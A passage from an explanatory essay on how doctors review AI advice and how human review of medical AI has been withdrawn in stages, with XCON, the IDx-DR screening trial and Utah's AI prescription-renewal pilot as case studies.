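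The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the program and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients did better with it.

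One explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and few improvements in primary care are that large. Most patients also recover from common infections whatever the clinic does. The program may also have improved the records more than the care. The panel judged diagnoses and plans from the officers' notes, and officers could copy the program's text into those notes. Officers with the program prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as appropriately as those without it.

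The trial also suggests that doctors can fail as reviewers by ignoring good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these must have involved sound advice, so accepting bad advice was a comparatively small problem in these clinics.

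This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. An officer who had already made a plan saw the alert as a criticism of it, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a suggestion while they were still forming their opinion. People may favour whichever answer they have first. If so, the same doctor could accept too much advice from one program and too little from another, depending on when each program gives it.

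### What might help doctors catch more errors

If people favour the first answer, a doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the advice should be harder to mislead. The Stanford group tried this design with ONCOCIN in the 1980s. Chanda's physicians also answered first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA disputed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. Judging first may reduce wrong acceptance but increase wrong rejection. Judging first makes most sense when the program is not much better than the doctor, and it lets the hospital measure how often the doctor and the program are each right.

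Doctors in a 1980 survey by Teach and Shortliffe wanted explanations above all, but the evidence that explanations help doctors catch errors is weak. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to different explanations. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct ones were not significantly better than none.

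Experienced doctors may benefit more from explanations of AI advice. In a Columbia University study described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, practising physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. One of the researchers suggested that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence.

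There is some evidence from aviation that training helps. In a flight simulation described in *Check the box!*, participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than others. Adding a second crew member did not help, which is a reason to doubt that a hospital could solve the problem by having two doctors sign each decision. *Do as AI say* proposes that doctors practise on cases selected to show where a particular program is strong and weak. This seems more promising than a general course, because doctors need to know which advice to doubt, not only that some of it will be wrong.

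Warning doctors about individual cases has produced the most direct success so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

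The trial did not separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other models might detect these more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. For example, if all four models had learned the same outdated treatment, the light would be green. Still, a warning that appears only on doubtful cases uses the doctor's attention much better than a general instruction to check everything.

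Lighter caseloads are the least tested of these remedies. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. Fewer patients and more breaks should help with the last two, but hospitals often buy such software so that each doctor can see more patients. Doctors with lighter caseloads would still be less likely to catch errors in a program that is usually right. If a program is wrong once in 200 cases, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day will meet an error only about once every two weeks and may stop looking for them.

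### What mock jurors thought of a radiologist who disagreed

*Check the box!* also reports that people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Doctors are already responsible in court for their decisions, but jurors may not judge them on accuracy alone.

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. In a similar case about a missed lung cancer, jurors also sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality.

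This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again, so missing the bleed is a worse failure. But the jurors knew that the warning was right, which she does not know when she reads the scan. If the system raises many false alarms, she has to dismiss most of them to do her job properly. Jurors were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the system's alarms were false.

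Radiologists who expect to be judged this way have a reason to follow an alarm even when they believe it is false. Following a false alarm means an unnecessary scan or biopsy for the patient, which seldom leads to a lawsuit, but if they dismiss an alarm that turns out to be correct, the program's output becomes evidence against them. A hospital could record and report how often its radiologists were right to dismiss an alarm, so that a jury could weigh this against the single case in which they were wrong.

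## Removing the human reviewer by stages

Review takes time, and the physicians who checked CORA's answers ended up less accurate than CORA alone. An autonomous system avoids both problems because its output takes effect without a specialist reviewing each case. But then nobody catches its mistakes before they do harm, so developers have either withdrawn review gradually or tested the system thoroughly before using it without review. Digital Equipment Corporation gradually withdrew review of its system for computer orders, starting in 1980. IDx tested its eye-screening program in a trial, and the FDA authorised the program in 2018. Utah began a staged experiment with prescription renewals in 2026.

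### XCON and its supervisor

XCON, originally called R1, turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into diagrams showing technicians where each part went. Customers could choose from about 420 components, so most machines were one of a kind. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part. Employees called technical editors worked out each configuration by hand. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed.

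John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, which worked forwards from the order, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, explained that XCON used its knowledge to build a single acceptable arrangement rather than trying several and keeping the best. He called this method Match.

Suppose an order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it. A rule for that situation adds one. The new controller has no place yet, so a second rule puts it in a cabinet with a free slot. Filling that slot changes which rules apply next. If two rules apply at once, the program uses the one written for the more specific situation. A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

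The program never went back to undo a choice. McDermott had expected to need rules that tested its work and corrected its errors, but found that the program worked without them. However, a person still had to notice if a rule was missing or wrong.

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) is unusually candid about how well this worked. McDermott's team had committed to a program that, by the end of September 1979, would configure at least 75% of orders correctly and be easy to correct on the rest. That target is harder than it sounds, because if mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, getting 75% of 1,000-step orders right allows only about three mistakes in 10,000 steps.

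In October and November, six experts checked the program's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than the human editors normally worked out. If each mistake was in a different order, 76% of the orders were right. The developers corrected the program after every ten orders, so no single version processed all 50.

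Digital started using XCON in January 1980. The technical editor for the computers it configured became its "supervisor", checking its diagrams and passing the correct ones to the technicians. Other American plants adopted XCON during the year, each with staff responsible for supervising it. From May to December, they filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected XCON to be getting at least 90% right by then.

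The program may not have got any worse. McDermott sorted the problems into five classes of roughly equal size:

- a wrong description of a component
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- a mistake in the order as someone had typed it in
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

Only the first three were the system's fault. Three-fifths of 40% is 24%, the same proportion as 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The test had been fairly accurate, but Digital's staff had hoped for better performance than it showed.

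By 1981 Digital was using XCON to configure almost all the VAX-11 computers it shipped, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which summarises later papers that McDermott co-wrote. Even after four years of use, former technical editors still watched its output and reported errors. Digital had moved its specialists from configuring every machine to checking XCON's work, but it never removed them entirely. Keeping the rules up to date was also expensive. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON's maintenance.

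### Why Digital used an imperfect program

The six experts thought that XCON, even with the faults they had just found, would probably do better than Digital's human configurers, whose attention lapses. The supervisor could stop a bad diagram before anyone built from it, and a mistake that got through caused delay and rework.

Using XCON was also the only practical way to finish it, because specialists could not list every exception in advance but recognised one when they saw a wrong diagram. Using it also exposed mistakes in the original specification, which no test against that specification would have found. Digital had wanted XCON largely because it would add missing parts to incomplete orders. But in July 1980 a plant manager complained about this feature, because the plants built what they could from an incomplete order while someone asked the customer about the rest.

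McDermott's one remaining worry was that many of XCON's supporters did not realise it "will always make mistakes". He doubted that a large corporation would be emotionally prepared to give real responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

### IDx-DR: thresholds agreed before the trial

A clinic cannot let a program learn from its mistakes on patients unless somebody catches those mistakes in time. IDx-DR was meant to run without a human reviewer, so its developers had to produce their evidence before clinics used it.

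The program screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness and responds best to early treatment. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. The program first checks whether the pictures are clear enough. Separate detectors then search them for signs of damage, such as small bleeds, and a final step combines the results. The clinic's result is either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the program has not detected more than mild disease.

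Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it at ten primary care sites. They discussed the thresholds with the FDA beforehand:

| | Must rule out a true value this low | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The program passed on both measures. The sensitivity result is slightly weaker than the headline figure suggests, because the interval extends below 85%. The trial showed convincingly that sensitivity was above 75%, but a true value such as 83% would fit the data.

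IDx paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the program before the first patient enrolled and kept the results from IDx until the end. The clinic staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them without seeing the program's results.

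The trial enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. Of these, 198 had more than mild disease. The program found 173 of them and missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 people with mild disease or none. It did best on the most dangerous cases, finding 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

The program rejected the photographs of another 33 people as too poor in quality, and ten of those people had the disease. A clinic therefore has to refer such patients too. If clinics had sent them home, the program would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. A further 40 people had no complete grading from the specialist centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if the program had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the minimum.

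An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop to less skilled photographers, a stricter standard of comparison and a less selected group of patients, all of which are features of a good field test.

### What the authorisation covers

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent blurred vision or previous laser treatment, among others.

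This narrow scope makes the program's accuracy easier to establish, but it leaves out things an eye specialist might notice. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the program did not flag six of them. It was not meant to detect glaucoma, but a patient who hears that the screening found nothing may reasonably think her eyes are healthy. The clinic therefore has to tell her which disease the program checked for.

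The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls "innovative but exceptional". This arrangement suits a system without a reviewer, because a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs cannot check the answer, and it would be unfair to blame her for a wrong one. Accepting liability also gives the company a financial reason to limit the program to patients it handles well.

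Removing the reviewer also makes the software's mistakes harder to find. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) notes that autonomous eye-screening programs serve more patients but lose continual feedback from clinicians. Specialists still discover the false alarms when they see the patients whom the program flags, but the patients whom it clears go home, and nobody may learn of a missed case until the patient's sight gets worse. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result, or about 4%, had the disease. A clinic could check for missed cases by sending a few randomly chosen cleared patients to a specialist each month. If 20 of the first 200 turned out to have the disease, the clinic would have good reason to stop and investigate.

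### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's experiment covers far more diseases. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant, to let its system renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the system checks her prescription history, asks her questions and either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers her to a physician. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The price is $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

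State and federal laws do not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The federal exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check would not cover Doctronic once doctors stopped checking its advice.

The list has about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum, from May, proposes that patients on several listed drugs, including two anticoagulants and a diuretic, have blood test results on file. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's medical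 and pharmacy boards raised concerns. Some of the drugs evidently needed more monitoring than the original list allowed for.

Review is supposed to end in stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they take effect and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the 250 applies to each class of medication. If so, ten classes would require 2,500 checks in advance, and a fault that affected only one class would be much easier to find.

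If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the formula for a run of successes would put the upper limit on the true rate at 1.2%. After 1,250 with none, the limit would be 0.24%, which would still allow 240 dangerous renewals a year in a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions. These checks would probably miss any problem that takes months to appear, such as slow kidney damage.

The system refers patients to a physician when it is uncertain, when they need new laboratory tests or when there are complications. The May memorandum proposed more specific triggers for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all make bleeding more likely. The system would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned operations. A "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. Even patients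 who answered "no" to every question would have to see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that.

### The first five months

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said about three months after the launch that physicians were still authorising every renewal and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

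TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these approximate numbers:

| System's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87, thinking it too cautious |

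Unnecessary referrals mostly waste time, and the state welcomed them in a new system. The 65 renewals matter more, because without review they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Most might have been harmless. Doctronic analyzed the earlier disagreements and rated none as worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk, but it was rating its own system.

Agreement is also a limited measure, as it was for Watson for Oncology. The physicians judged each request on information the system had gathered, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. They could also see its recommendation, which may have made them more likely to agree. A better test would have some physicians interview patients themselves and decide before learning what the system recommended.

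Doctronic's earlier evidence has the same weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Neither figure covers renewals, which depend on whether a drug that once suited the patient still does. One of the founders called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, but these results don't support that claim.

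### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's contract with Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), preserves an injured patient's right to seek any legal remedy from the company. Doctronic must protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims, and it has bought malpractice insurance for the system. The licensing division agreed not to pursue a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal.

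Doctronic's terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for these renewals. It is uncertain whether a court would have enforced either term, but a patient who read them might well have given up before asking a lawyer. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, wrote about the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). As TechTarget reports, she found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after people have accepted it and faces less scrutiny than it did at the start.

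### Limits that a clinician sets in advance

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, adjusts insulin doses within limits that a clinician sets in advance, so the clinician does not have to approve each change.

Suppose a doctor allows a program to vary a patient's daily insulin dose between 10 and 30 units, by no more than 2 units every three days. These figures are invented. If the patient types in a blood sugar reading of 300 when it was really 130, the program might raise the dose, but only by 2 units, and later readings would probably reveal the mistake. A program free to choose any dose could cause far more harm from the same error.

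A dose of 20 units is well inside the range but may be too much if the patient falls ill and stops eating. The doctor therefore also needs a rule for stopping, such as an immediate referral after any low reading. She has at least considered this patient and decided how much freedom to give the program, whereas in Utah the doctor who wrote the original prescription need not have known that an AI system might renew it.

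### What a staged release needs

These cases suggest a method for removing the human reviewer. The developer starts with a narrow task, sets the required accuracy before testing, removes review in stages, keeps measuring errors afterwards, and names someone who will be responsible for any harm.

| | XCON | IDx-DR | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One model of computer at first | One eye disease, in adults without an earlier diagnosis | Renewals only, but about 190 drugs for many diseases |
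| Accuracy fixed in advance | 75% of orders | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Benchmarks for each phase, in a plan the state can amend |
| Review removed in steps | A supervisor at first, then reports of problems | No: the trial came first, then use without review | Checks before renewal, then afterwards |
| Errors measured in use | Yes, through problem reports | False alarms come to light more easily than missed cases | Monthly reports to the state |
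| Someone answers for harm | Digital paid for its own mistakes | The manufacturer, by contract | Doctronic, though its terms of service denied it |

Passing a threshold means little if the developer can then change the program, which is why an outside firm locked IDx-DR during its trial. XCON changed constantly, but Digital's staff kept checking it. A system that changes often and has no reviewer would need a new test after each important change.

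A staged plan also needs a standard of accuracy, not just a number of cases to review. If physicians disagree with 9% of renewals in the first 250 cases, somebody has to decide whether 9% is low enough to go on. It is much better to set the limit beforehand, because a company that has spent a year on a pilot will be tempted to accept whatever result it got.

### Physicians' objections and the case for access

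The American Medical Association's 2026 policies support physician oversight of medical AI. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said of the Utah pilot that AI used without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", as Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

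In April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This reply addressed the immediate concern, but not the objection to what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing them.

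The office's better reply was that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue with limited review of recent test results, and Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. The office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a full medical record is most useful in long-term illness. A record may show failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy, while the dispensing history shows only which drugs the patient collected. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records or see a physician by video.

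The board is right that patients on long-term drugs need reassessment, but a doctor who approves forty requests in a row without speaking to anyone isn't reassessing patients. The board's argument therefore supports regular appointments, like the 90-day visit the state proposed for anticoagulants, better than it supports requiring a physician's signature on every refill.

Supporters of autonomy point out that many patients have no doctor to review anything. The memorandum cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider and that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. The second estimate is of little use in judging the pilot, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and easier renewals would help only those who ran out.

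The case is stronger for eye screening. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have retinopathy and that half of all the patients see a specialist. A specialist who made no mistakes would find only 100 cases. With a sensitivity of 87%, IDx-DR would find the same number if the clinic photographed 58% of its patients, and 174 if it photographed all of them. That may be achievable. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Real specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73%. However, patients flagged by the program still have to see a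 specialist for treatment, and some will not.

Others defend autonomy by appealing to accuracy, as Mazoué did in 1990. A 2026 study compared an autonomous system called MIRA with physicians on simulated patient records. This can be a sensible early step because nobody gets hurt and every doctor and program can be tested on the same cases. But whoever creates a simulated record decides which facts it contains. A real record may list a drug that the patient stopped taking months ago, or omit one she buys without a prescription. A real patient may also misunderstand a question, conceal how much she drinks or fail to return for a test.

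Even tests on real images from a laboratory collection overstated how well IDx-DR would perform in clinics. Its sensitivity was 97% in those tests but 87% when clinic staff took the photographs. A system that has beaten physicians on simulated records could next be tested alongside them on real patients, with its decisions hidden from the people giving treatment. The Leeds team did this in 1971.
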